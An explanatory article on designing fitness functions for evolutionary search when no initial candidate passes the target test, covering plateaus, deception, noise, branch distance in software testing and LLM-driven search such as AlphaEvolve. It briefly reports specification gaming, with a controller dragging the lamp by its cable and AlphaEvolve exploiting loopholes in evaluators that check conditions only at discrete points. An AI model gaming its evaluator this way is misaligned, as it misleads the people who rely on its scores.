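# Designing a fitness function when no initial candidate shows the target behaviour

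## Evolutionary search and the case where every first candidate fails

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for solutions by imitating natural selection. The computer tests a population of attempted solutions, called candidates, makes altered copies of those that did best, and tests the copies in turn. A candidate may be a program, a mechanical design, or a controller, which is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. The method suits problems where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write one down. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes robot designers in this position, who can name the task but do not know how the robot will carry it out.

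Evolutionary search depends on some attempts being better than others. On a hard task, the first attempts, which are usually random, may all fail outright, leaving no best one to copy.

### One turn of the loop

*Evolutionary robotics*, a 2015 review of the field that breeds robot controllers and bodies in this way, describes the usual cycle. The first candidates typically come from a random generator. For each one, the experimenter builds or simulates the robot that its code describes, puts it in its environment, watches it for a while, and computes a number from what happened. That number determines which candidates become parents. Random changes to the parents' code produce the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some candidate is good enough or the budget of trials runs out.

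The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate a number, and the evaluator is the code that runs the candidate and computes that number.

Suppose an engineer wants a small wheeled robot to drive to a lamp ten metres away. The engineer starts with four controllers, A to D, with random settings, and runs the robot with each one for thirty seconds. The fitness function is how many metres closer to the lamp the robot is at the end of the run. A scores 1, B scores 2, C scores 3 and D scores 4.

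Now the computer has to select parents. One common rule draws them at random with chances proportional to score. The four scores add up to 10, so each draw picks A with a chance of 10%, B with 20%, C with 30% and D with 40%. Four draws might well produce D twice, C once and B once, in which case A leaves no descendants. The computer then copies each parent and nudges a few numbers in the copy, a step called mutation. (Many systems also splice the code of two parents together, which is crossover.)

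The four children each get thirty seconds too. Suppose the two children of D score 5 and 3, the child of C scores 2 and the child of B scores 2. Most of the changes did no good, and two did harm. But one child has come closer to the lamp than any candidate in the first generation, and the average has risen from 2.5 to 3. In the next round, the best child will be the most likely parent.

Under the proportional rule, the expected score of a parent is the population's average score plus the variance of the scores divided by that average. Here the average is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, so a parent scores 3 on average, half a metre better than the population. Dividing every score by a thousand would not change the chances of selection, so a population of very bad candidates can still evolve as long as some are less bad than others. If all four scores are equal, though, the variance is zero and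 parents have no advantage. Selection rules that use only the ranking of the candidates also give no advantage when every candidate is tied.

### The target test and the proxy objective

The engineer chose distance closed as the score, but wants a robot that gets to the lamp. Getting to the lamp is the target behaviour, and the yes-or-no check for it is the target test. For a candidate x, the test result T(x) is 1 if the robot touches the lamp within thirty seconds and 0 otherwise. A fitness function that gives credit only for passing this test is a direct reward.

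The number of metres closed is an intermediate measure, a quantity that can vary among candidates that all fail the target test. A proxy objective, P(x), is a fitness function built from one or more such measures and used to guide search toward the target. The first generation looks like this under each of them.

| Candidate | P(x), metres closed | Chance of selection under P | T(x), touches the lamp | Chance of selection under T |
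|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 0 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 0 | 25% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 0 | 25% |
| D | 4 | 40% | 0 | 25% |

The last column uses T as the score, so the proportional rule divides zero by zero and the programmer has to supply a fallback. The natural one is to choose parents at random. A ranking rule does no better, because all four candidates tie and the "top half" is whichever two the sorting routine happened to list first. Under either rule, D gets no advantage over A for coming within six metres of the lamp. Copying and mutation continue, but chance decides which candidates are copied. Increasing the reward for success doesn't help, because every candidate still scores zero.

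A direct reward becomes informative at the first success. If one candidate in a population of a hundred passes and the rest fail, the proportional rule makes that candidate the parent of the entire next generation. The problem is that on a hard task, the first success can take longer than any realistic budget allows.

### The bootstrap problem

The name for this situation, the bootstrap problem, comes from evolutionary robotics. Evolution fails to start because all the first candidates score equally badly. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), which cites a 1997 paper by Gomez and Miikkulainen for the problem, says that the fitness gradient is then missing and the process drifts in an uninteresting part of the space of solutions. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) defines the problem as minimal fitness throughout the initial population.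 This is the usual case, but the arithmetic above shows that equal scores cause the failure, whatever their level.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate this problem with foraging. A robot must find objects scattered around an arena, pick them up and carry them to a nest, and the fitness function counts the objects at the nest when the trial ends. This is less strict than a yes-or-no test, because two objects score higher than one, but it doesn't help at the beginning. If the objects are sparse and the controllers are random, with no ability to navigate, recognise an object or find the nest, there is only a tiny chance that any of them delivers even one object. Nelson and colleagues call such controllers "sub-minimally competent", meaning they have no detectable ability at the task.

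One of those random controllers may well bump into more objects than the others, or travel farther before it gets stuck in a corner. These differences can't be detected with a fitness function that counts only deliveries, but a proxy objective can include them in the score.

The frequency of this problem is hard to establish. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) calls it the main cause of failure on complex tasks and credits that view to Mouret and Doncieux, two researchers in evolutionary robotics. The claim looks more like expert judgement than a count. Nelson and colleagues point out that most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published, so the literature is a poor source for counting failures.

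Nelson and colleagues are also wary of relying on intermediate rewards. Their survey classifies fitness functions by how much advance knowledge of the solution the designer builds in. Functions that reward only the finished task build in the least, but the field had largely dismissed them because of the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless think that truly complex behaviour requires some selection on the finished task, because rewards for particular ways of acting mostly refine a strategy that a human already had in mind. Designers therefore have reason to add intermediate measures, but only as many as the search needs.

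### What can go wrong with a score

According to *Evolutionary robotics*, a fitness measure must rise, on average, along the whole path from the first random solutions to the one the designer wants. This condition is hard to meet, and a measure can fail it at the start or later in the search. Four terms describe the most common problems.

A plateau is a region of the search space, the set of all possible candidates, in which every candidate has the same score. Under a direct reward, every failing candidate scores zero, so a search that begins among them has no differences in score to guide it.

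A fitness function is deceptive when improving the score leads search away from the target behaviour. If a wall stands between the robot and the lamp, for example, rewarding straight-line closeness favours controllers that press up against the wall over those that start going around it.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. If a random controller ends up near the lamp, that may be fair evidence that it steers by light. After a hundred generations of selection for nearness, the same result may only show that the controller has some behaviour that works in that one arena.

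Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. For example, if the fitness function rewards reducing the distance between a robot and a lamp, and the lamp's cable trails across the floor, a controller can score well by snagging the cable and dragging the lamp toward the robot.

A plateau and deception call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because the target test keeps returning zero in both cases. More variety in the candidates' code may help a population leave a small plateau, but it may not be enough when the score is misleading. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* warns that if the fitness function actively misguides the search, evolution can fail however much genetic diversity the population has.

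### When a language model writes the variants

For most of the field's history, variation meant random changes to numbers or code. In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model writes the new variants, which are usually programs. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on 67 mathematical problems and describe the same loop as in the lamp example. The population starts as a few simple programs. The language model receives some of the better programs and writes modified versions, drawing on the parents' logic and any advice from the user. The evaluator, which they also call the fitness function, is fixed code, typically supplied by the user, that runs each program and returns a number.

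Often the programs in the population search for an answer instead of producing one directly. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best mathematical object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of objects that takes little compute.

A language model improves the odds at the start because it can write a plausible first program where a random generator would produce noise, but selection works as before. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a small loop that keeps the top fifth of the population as possible parents, draws among them in proportion to fitness, and gives zero to any output that is invalid or unparseable. If the fitness function in such a loop were a target test that no program passes yet, a program one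 line short of working would get the same zero as gibberish.

Programs on a plateau may also change less randomly than they did in older systems. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that language models used as a source of variation seem to push programs toward particular structures, and asks how the models behave without selection. This situation arises in practice when every candidate scores zero. The programs may well keep changing in a consistent direction, but that direction comes from the model's biases and need not lead toward the target.

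*EvoMaestro* (2026) says that these systems can be used when solutions are executable programs and an automatic evaluation can score them safely with a computable, sufficiently reliable metric. A perfectly accurate target test meets the second condition, but can still give the search no guidance when every first candidate fails. The experience of Georgiev and colleagues suggests that a smooth score helps. They found AlphaEvolve excellent at problems with a smooth score that it could climb, and sometimes poor at others. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch one another, they could have counted the touching cylinders, but they used a continuous score based on distances instead. They report that this made the search faster and more successful.

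The effort needed to find such a score varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months of considerable effort discovering the constraints and reward landscapes that would steer it to valid solutions. The choice of problems probably explains part of this difference. Most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied already concerned the size of some numerical quantity, so much of the score came from the mathematics, whereas someone who starts with only a yes-or-no requirement has to invent a score.

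If a score lets the system improve gradually, the system can also exploit flaws in that score. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in their evaluators, for example where the code approximated a condition that should hold everywhere by checking it only at discrete points.

### The designer's tasks, in order

If every candidate in the first generation scores zero, the designer should first find out why. The cause can be a plateau in the fitness landscape, a bug in the evaluator, or an encoding that cannot express any solution. A new proxy objective will not fix either of the last two.

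If the cause is a plateau, the designer looks for intermediate measures that differ among the current failures and plausibly rise on the way to success. If there are several, the designer has to combine or order them. Fitness shaping adds rewards for these measures to the fitness function. Staged evolution uses a sequence of tasks or scores that ends with the target. Some methods also select for behavioural diversity, which is how much candidates differ in what they do rather than in their code.

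Because P decides which candidates survive, a population can keep improving on P until the budget runs out while T, the score on the target test, stays at zero. The designer therefore has to measure T for every promising candidate throughout the run, even in generations when T has no influence on selection.

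## Why rewarding only the target fails, and how to tell what is wrong

Suppose the target behaviour needs k separate steps, and each trial (one new candidate run through the evaluator) gets each step right independently with probability q. Under a direct reward, a candidate scores only if it gets all k steps right at once, which has probability q^k, so the first success takes 1/q^k trials on average. If the search can keep each step as it finds it, it needs about 1/q trials for each successive step, or k/q in total.

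If the target behaviour takes five steps and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a trial, finding all five at once takes 10^15 trials on average, while finding them one by one takes 5,000. At a thousand trials per second, the first search takes more than 30,000 years and the second takes five seconds.

The smaller figure depends on three conditions that a real task may not meet. The evaluator must be able to detect a step when the rest of the behaviour is missing. Offspring must inherit their parents' steps. There must also be an order in which each step is within reach of the previous one and raises the score by itself. If the evaluator can score the first two steps but not the last three, the search takes 2,000 trials to find those two and then about a billion to find the other three together, so the longest stretch without a reward accounts for nearly all of the trials.

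Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, used a similar calculation to answer the objection that Darwinian evolution would have needed too much time. They compared two ways of guessing a hidden word. If the guesser learns only whether the whole word is right, a word of L letters from an alphabet of K takes K^L rounds on average. If the guesser learns which letters are right and keeps them, it takes only about K log L rounds. The guesser works on all the letters at once and can find them in any order, so five steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per round, would take about 2,280 rounds. But this method needs feedback on each letter, which rewarding only the target never gives. In the Avida experiment, described in a later section, self-copying programs evolved a complex logic function only when simpler functions also earned rewards.

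### Waiting times on strings of bits

Theorists study this problem on strings of 0s and 1s, where they can calculate the waiting times precisely. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, has one parent and one child. It starts from a random string of n bits, copies it, flips each bit of the copy with a small probability (usually 1/n), and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the parent (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014, *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*). The functions below all have the string of all 1s as their target and differ only in how much they reward partial progress.

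OneMax counts the 1s, so each correct bit earns a point wherever it is, and the algorithm can get the bits right in any order. Hwang and colleagues proved that the expected number of evaluations for n bits is very close to e·n·ln n − 1.89n + 1.36 ln n + 0.60, which is about 443 for 50 bits.

LeadingOnes counts the 1s before the first 0, so 11101111 scores only 3. Progress must run from left to right, as in the calculation with k steps. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives the exact expected time for any mutation rate. At a rate of 1/n it is (n²/2) × ((1 − 1/n)^(1−n) − 1 + 1/n), or 2,139 evaluations for 50 bits. The rough formula k/q gives 2,500, because each of the 50 steps needs a particular bit to flip, which has a 1/50 chance. About half the bits are already 1 by luck when their turn comes, which reduces the expected number of evaluations, but children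 that fix the next bit and break an earlier one partly offset this.

The needle function rewards only the target, giving one point to the string of all 1s and nothing to any other string. For strings of n bits and mutation rate p, Doerr and Kelley's formula for the expected number of evaluations is the sum of C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)^j) for j from 1 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of n. For 50 bits and p = 1/50, the total is about 1.8 × 10^15, which would take 56 years at a million evaluations per second. There are only about 1.1 × 10^15 strings of 50 bits, so the algorithm is slower on average than guessing a random string each time, because about 36% of its children are exact copies of the parent and waste an evaluation.

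Changing the mutation rate helps little. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) gives the expected time on the needle function as roughly the size of the plateau multiplied by the wait for a mutation that changes the candidate. A higher rate shortens that wait by producing fewer exact copies, but it can cut the total time by little more than a third.

Doerr and Kelley also study a function between these extremes. It divides the string into blocks and gives a point for each block of all 1s, counting from the left and stopping at the first block that contains a 0. With blocks of one bit it is LeadingOnes, and with a single block of 50 bits it is the needle. Their method gives the following expected times for 50 bits.

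| What earns a point | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|
| Each 1, anywhere (OneMax) | 443 |
| Each 1 in the unbroken run from the left (LeadingOnes) | 2,139 |
| Each complete block of 5, from the left | about 6,200 |
| Each complete block of 10, from the left | about 49,000 |
| Each complete block of 25, from the left | about 230 million |
| All 50 bits together (needle) | about 1.8 × 10^15 |

A coarse score can therefore be good enough. Rewarding every fifth bit instead of every bit makes the search only about three times slower, whereas a single reward at the halfway point requires hundreds of millions of evaluations. Real tasks rarely divide into equal blocks, but a designer who can't measure every small improvement may still be able to add a reward partway through the longest gap between rewards.

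### What a run of failures proves

On a real task, nobody knows q or k, and the designer may know only that N candidates have failed. If candidates are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N. So after N failures, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/N. For example, after 10,000 failures the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000.

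This is only an upper limit. A million failures are compatible with a success rate of 1 in a million, in which case another few million samples would probably produce a success, but also with the rate of 1 in 10^15 from the five-step example. Looking for the separate steps is a much faster way to tell these cases apart than counting more failures. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance, about ten of 10,000 candidates should show any given step, though the evaluator has to record the step for you to find them.

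The samples also have to be independent draws from the same source. Ten thousand mutated descendants of one bad parent reveal little about the rest of the search space. The same problem arises when a language model keeps writing near-copies of one program.

### When a direct reward is enough

A proxy objective is unnecessary when random sampling can find the target soon enough. If the success rate is p, then 3/p independent samples give a 95% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and one second per evaluation, this takes a little over eight hours of computing, which may well be easier than designing and checking a proxy. A small search space can also be searched without a proxy. The (1+1) EA needs only about 6,590 evaluations on a 12-bit needle function.

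Starting near the target may not help much unless the search keeps returning to the starting point. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long evolution takes to discover a new function on a flat fitness landscape. Even if the search starts a few mutations from the target, the expected time can grow exponentially with sequence length, because far more sequences lie far from the target than near it, so random drift tends to lead away from it. They propose a process that repeatedly produces the nearby starting point. Most searches still drift away, but with enough restarts, one is very likely to succeed in a time that grows only polynomially with sequence length.

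In the 50-bit needle problem, one mutation of a string with two wrong bits hits the target with a chance of about 1 in 6,600. An algorithm that returns to that string after each failure therefore needs about 6,600 trials on average, while one that accepts every change and drifts away still needs around 10^15. If a language model can supply a nearly correct first program (a later section covers such seeding), it may be better to keep making variants of that program than to let the population drift from it. With a direct reward, however, we cannot tell which failed program is nearly correct.

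### Four causes of a stall

If the success rate is too low for a direct reward, or the target test still returns zero with a proxy objective in place, the designer has to find out what is blocking the search. Four common causes are no signal, a deceptive signal, a representation that cannot express a solution, and noise larger than the differences in score.

**No signal.** To test for this, the designer can score a few hundred varied candidates and count the distinct values. If all the scores tie, the population is on a plateau. Ties can also appear later, after the population has earned all the easy rewards, so the designer should repeat the count on variants of the current best candidate. In the table above, the algorithm is always on a plateau when it needs a complete block. Scores that differ among random candidates but tie among variants of the best one suggest a gap in the rewards at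 the stage the best candidate has reached.

**A deceptive signal.** A trap function is the standard small example. In the version that *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) uses, a group of k bits scores k if all of them are 1. Otherwise it scores k − 1 minus the number of 1s. With four bits, the scores are:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
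| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A string with three 1s is one flip from the target, 1111, but has the worst score. Selection mostly removes 1s until the string is 0000, and from there only flipping all four bits at once can improve the score.

Deception can slow a search far more than having no signal. Suppose a 50-bit string consists of ten traps of five bits each. Once a block has settled at 00000, the chance that a mutation flips all five bits is 1 in 50^5, or about 1 in 310 million. The bound in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) grows with 50^5, and clearing all ten blocks takes on the order of a billion evaluations. The whole string took about 6,200 evaluations when blocks of five gave no partial credit. A single trap covering all 50 bits has an expected time on the order of 50^50, or 10^85, evaluations, far more than the needle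 requires.

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* notes that deception typically arises when a fitness function doesn't adequately reward the intermediate steps. In the deceptive maze, a robot task described in a later section, rewarding closeness misleads the search just as it does with the lamp behind the wall. A designer who has a working solution, perhaps from an easier version of the task, can test for deception by undoing the solution one step at a time and scoring each result. Scores that fall at first and then rise as the candidate gets farther from the solution indicate a trap.

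Another test is to run a search that does not prefer high scores. Weise, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Fitness Assignment*, changed the (1+1) EA so that it prefers whichever score it has encountered less often. On a trap covering the whole string, its average time in their experiments grew roughly as n² ln n, whereas the ordinary algorithm needs time of order n^n. On OneMax and LeadingOnes, it was slower than the ordinary algorithm by a factor that grew roughly in proportion to n. This kind of search doesn't help on a plateau, but if it passes the target test and the ordinary one doesn't, deception is the likely cause.

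The trap in Weise and colleagues' experiments was fully deceptive in the ordinary sense, but its score still ranked the strings by their number of 1s. The ranking was backwards, so an algorithm that didn't depend on its direction could follow it. This qualifies a common view, found in *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms with On-the-Fly Population Size Adjustment*, that a fully deceptive problem is like a needle in a haystack that no algorithm can find efficiently. Deceptive scores in real problems may not be so regular.

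**The representation may be unable to express a solution.** A robot controller with no input from a light sensor cannot steer by light, however good its fitness function is. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* lists "completeness" among the properties of a good encoding, meaning that every solution has some code that produces it. A designer can test this directly by writing a solution by hand in the same encoding and running it through the evaluator. Such planted solutions (discussed in a later section) also catch bugs in the evaluator. Failing to write one is weaker evidence about the encoding, since the designer may just not have thought of the right program.

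An encoding can also contain solutions that selection cannot build up gradually. The same overview recommends "causality", meaning that small changes to the code should cause small changes in behaviour. If a child's score is unrelated to its parent's, selecting good parents doesn't help, and the search becomes a series of independent guesses. You can test for this by producing a few hundred children without selection and comparing their scores with their parents' scores.

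**Noise can be larger than the real differences in score.** Evaluator noise is the variation in score when the same candidate is run repeatedly. Suppose one controller brings the lamp-seeking robot 25 centimetres closer on average than another, but random starting positions make each result vary with a standard deviation of one metre. If the noise is normally distributed, a single run of each controller picks the better one about 57% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each raises this to 76%. The designer can test for noise by scoring a few candidates twenty times each and comparing the spread of each candidate's scores with the differences between the candidates' averages. If the ranking changes from one repetition to the next, selection depends mostly on chance.

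### Whether to score a candidate again

Scoring the parent again each time it competes with a child is the obvious remedy for noise, but it can make matters worse. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses LeadingOnes with an evaluator that sometimes flips one random bit before scoring. An algorithm that rescores the parent at every comparison tolerates such errors only at rates of order log(n)/n², or roughly one evaluation in several hundred for 50 bits. One unlucky score can make a good parent look terrible, and a much worse child then replaces it. An earlier guarantee, described in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018), covered only error rates up to 1/(6en²), or about 1 in 41,000 for 50 bits.

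If the algorithm keeps the parent's first score instead, it tolerates constant error rates. For the version that flips exactly one bit per mutation, Antipov and Doerr's bound for 50 bits is about 3,400 evaluations at a 10% error rate, compared with 2,500 without noise. A parent may keep a falsely high score for a while, but the search recovers once it produces a child whose true score is that high.

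*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) studied noise in LLM-driven evolutionary search, where the score often comes from a small random sample of test problems. In the main experiments, a language model wrote heuristics for packing bins and planning routes, and the loop scored parent and child on a fresh sample at each comparison. Larger samples led to better programs after 150 steps in six of seven settings. Li's theory also implies that noise alone can create a plateau. Under certain conditions, average quality stops rising, and it stops at a lower level when the evaluator is noisier. The experiments did not establish whether real runs reach this state, and the theory's numerical predictions were often wrong.

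Li also found a drawback to keeping old scores. The recorded score favours lucky candidates, and in one exploratory run it overstated true quality by up to three times the gain from using a larger sample. The two results are compatible, because a score can be accurate enough to guide the search but too inflated to report. A designer who keeps first scores during the search should therefore run the winner on fresh trials before trusting its score.

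### Reading a flat score curve

*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) offers a rule for diagnosing a stall from the graph of the best score in each generation, without running these tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a transformation from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. A small language model wrote the first programs in a purpose-built language of 41 operations, and evolution then varied them for up to 200 generations or ten minutes. The fitness function was the share of pixels that a program got right in the example outputs. Evolution raised the number of solved puzzles from two to six out of 60.

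Dyachenko suggests that a low, flat score probably means the language cannot express the rule, while a high, flat score may mean the population is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score. If the score is still rising at the end, the run may only need more generations. This is a reasonable first guess, but Dyachenko's own runs show that the score curve is weak evidence of the cause.

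Three example runs started from random programs instead of the language model's. After 200 generations, their best scores were 79.73%, 93.50% and 83.18%. Whether 80% is high depends on the puzzle. If most of the correct output is background, a program that prints an empty grid can match most of the pixels without implementing any of the rule. The designer would need to know what such trivial programs score before judging whether a run's score is high or low.

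The system had solved all three puzzles when it started from the language model's programs, so the full language could express an answer to each. But the random runs had only 27 core operations, and the missing 14 might have been essential, so even the run at 93.50% could have stalled because of its representation. The runs may also have needed more time. The four solutions that evolution added appeared after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations, and some runs improved suddenly after several generations without progress.

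Noise is the easiest cause to rule out here, since a fixed program should get the same pixels right every time it runs on the same grids. To separate the other causes, one could try to rewrite a successful program using only the core operations and, if that works, damage it one instruction at a time while watching the pixel score. A steady decline would mean that the score is a useful guide near the solution, and a sudden drop to the level of an empty grid would point to a missing signal. Dyachenko proposes a broader experiment: running all 60 puzzles with and without the language model's programs, keeping all 41 operations and every other setting the same, and possibly allowing more than 200 generations.

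## Turning a yes-or-no target into a measured distance

Many yes-or-no tests take a measurement, such as the distance between the robot and the lamp, and reduce it to pass or fail. A designer who keeps the measurement can score each failed candidate by how far it fell short.

Search-based software testing relies on this idea. Testers want inputs (the candidates) that make a program run a particular line (the target behaviour), because a bug in a line that no test has run can stay hidden. Random inputs may fail to reach that line for a very long time. *An empirical investigation into branch coverage for C programs* (Lakhotia, McMinn and Harman, 2010) traces the method to a 1976 paper by Miller and Spooner, who turned the conditions along a path through a program into a function that an optimiser could work on. *Automated Software Test Data Generation* (Korel, 1990) developed this into a score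 found by running the program and measuring how far a failed condition was from holding.

### Approach level and branch distance

Suppose a program takes three integers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9,999, and contains this code:

```
if a == 2*b:
    if c == a + b:
        target line
```

An input that reaches the target line must have a = 2b and c = 3b, so b can be anything from 0 to 3,333. That makes 3,334 solutions among 10^12 possible inputs, so random sampling succeeds about once in 300 million tries.

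Baars, Harman and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Search-Based Testing*, describe the standard fitness function, which has two parts. The approach level counts the conditions guarding the target that the run never reached. The branch distance, d, measures how far the run was from satisfying the condition where it went wrong. For the condition a = 2b, d is the difference between a and 2b, ignoring the sign. The score is

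approach level + d/(d + 1)

Lower scores are better, and 0 means that the target line ran.

| Input (a, b, c) | Where it fails | Approach level | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 30, 5) | First condition | 1 | 40 | 1 + 40/41, about 1.976 |
| (60, 30, 5) | Second condition | 0 | 85 | 85/86, about 0.988 |
| (60, 30, 90) | Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because d/(d + 1) is always below 1, an input that passes the first condition always ranks above one that doesn't. Raw distances alone, 40 and 85, would put the first two rows in the wrong order, and selection would drive the search away from the second condition.

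The approach level isn't enough alone either. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, shows that merely counting conditions produces a flat step for each condition, and the search is random on each step. In this program, every input that fails the first condition would get the same score, and only 1 random input in 20,000 passes it.

With both parts, a simple search works quickly. The alternating variable method, which Korel introduced to this field, changes one input at a time. It tries a step of 1 in each direction and takes larger steps for as long as the score improves. If the steps double each time, a search from (100, 30, 5) first lowers a to 60. Any further change to a or b then makes the score worse, so the search moves on to c and raises it to 90. It reaches the target in fewer than 40 runs of the program.

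Other kinds of condition need their own distances. For x < y, the natural choice is x − y, but this is 0 when x equals y, even though the condition fails, so tools add a constant to the distance of a failed condition. Baars and colleagues add 1 for equalities too, which would change the first score in the table to 1 + 41/42. McMinn reports a rule that adds the two distances for "A and B" and takes the smaller one for "A or B", where satisfying either condition is enough.

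The formula that scales d to between 0 and 1 can also matter. Arcuri (2013), in *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, found several flaws in the function researchers usually used and proposed a simpler one. Rounding is one danger. Baars and colleagues mention 1 − 1.001^(−d) as an alternative to d/(d + 1), but in double-precision arithmetic the alternative rounds to exactly 1 once d passes about 37,000, so all worse inputs tie and the plateau returns. With d/(d + 1), neighbouring whole-number distances remain distinct into the tens of millions.

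### When one condition gets in the way of the next

The standard score deals with one condition at a time, which can lead the search into a dead end. Suppose the search has reached (8000, 4000, 9999). The first condition holds, but the second requires c to be 12000, which is out of range. Changing a or b alone breaks the first condition and raises the approach level, so every change to a single variable makes the score worse. A search that changes one variable at a time can't escape, because it would have to lower a and b together.

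This dead end is common. If the search always adjusts a first, it succeeds only when b starts at 3,333 or less, which happens in about a third of random starts. Restarting from new random values solves the problem here, but a program with ten linked conditions could need far more restarts.

McMinn suggests evaluating all the conditions at once, where the code between them doesn't change the variables. If the score is the sum of the two raw distances, (8000, 4000, 9999) scores 0 + 2,001. Lowering a by 1 adds 1 to the first distance and takes 1 off the second, so the total doesn't change. After two such steps, lowering b by 1 satisfies the first condition again and brings the total down to 1,998. A search that accepts ties can therefore reach this better score. But if each distance goes through d/(d + 1) before the addition, the same search rejects the first step, because lowering a by 1 adds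 a half to the first term and takes less than a millionth off the second.

Baars and colleagues tested a similar score, computed by analysing the code ahead of the failed condition and adding up the distances for the remaining conditions. On industrial and open-source programs, it reduced the number of evaluations by 23% on average for the alternating variable method and by 8% for a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm may have gained less because crossover and mutation can change several variables at once, so such dead ends hinder it less.

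### The flag problem

A small change to the program can destroy the guidance:

```
first_ok = (a == 2*b)
if first_ok:
    if c == a + b:
        target line
```

This program behaves exactly like the original, but its first condition now reads a flag, a variable that is either true or false. The distance from false to true is always 1, so every input that fails the first condition scores 1 + 1/2. The inputs (100, 30, 5) and (61, 30, 5) tie, although the second is only one step from passing. *Testability Transformation* describes the result as a possibly large plateau of low fitness and a possibly small one of high fitness, with nothing to guide the search from the low plateau to the high one.

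How much this matters depends on which conditions the flag stores. Here, random sampling satisfies the flagged condition after about 20,000 tries, which may be feasible. If the programmer stored both conditions in a single flag, each random try would again have a 1 in 300 million chance of success.

The usual remedy is a testability transformation, which rewrites the program only for the search. Here the tool replaces "if first_ok" with "if a == 2*b", which restores the distance of 40 for (100, 30, 5). Once the search finds an input that reaches the target, the tester runs it on the original program and discards the rewritten one. The rewriting is safe as long as the same inputs reach the target in both versions.

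Simple substitution doesn't work when a loop sets the flag, because any pass may set it and no single expression can replace it. *Evolutionary testing in the presence of loop-assigned flags* (2004) introduces a transformation for this case. Flags can also come from library functions, such as those that convert text into another data type. *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs* (Arcuri and Galeotti, 2021) provides transformations for common library functions.

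Another difficult case is a flag that one function computes and returns to another. In *Recovering Fitness Gradients for Interprocedural Boolean Flags in Search-Based Testing*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) found this problem in 11.8% of the methods (functions that belong to a class) in 150 open-source Java projects. Rewriting such code without changing its behaviour is hard, so they left its logic alone and added instructions that record distances inside the called function as it runs. Their tool then combines those distances into one number for the condition that reads the flag. On 807 affected methods, this slightly raised the share of branches that the tests reached in the same amount of time, from 47.9% to 51.1%.

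Flags are only one reason the standard score can be flat. Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, studied 331 Java classes, where each candidate was a sequence of calls to the class. They made random changes for 1,000 steps without selection and recorded the approach level and branch distance for every branch. Most of the landscape still consisted of plateaus. Besides flags, common causes were code in private methods, which a test can't call directly, and methods that stop with an error when the input breaks a precondition. In both cases, the run often ends or goes elsewhere before it reaches a condition whose distance could guide the search.

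### Seven cylinders and eight

The same idea works for problems unrelated to program branches. In the cylinder problem mentioned earlier, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would be a poor guide at the start, because two randomly placed cylinders almost never touch exactly. Practically every first candidate would score zero, or worse if its cylinders overlapped.

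Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when the distance between their axes is 2. For each pair, Georgiev and colleagues subtracted the distance between the axes from 2 and squared the result. The loss is the sum of these squares, and it is zero only if every pair touches. A pair whose axes are 2.1 apart adds 0.01 and a pair at 2.01 adds 0.0001, so a pair adds less to the loss as its distance approaches 2, even when no pair touches yet.

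For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10^−23 in two hours, which means that no pair misses touching by more than a few trillionths of the radius. Such a small loss still doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders can touch, using computations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. AlphaEvolve produced only an approximate numerical arrangement, but Georgiev and colleagues note that similar techniques could produce a rigorous proof from it.

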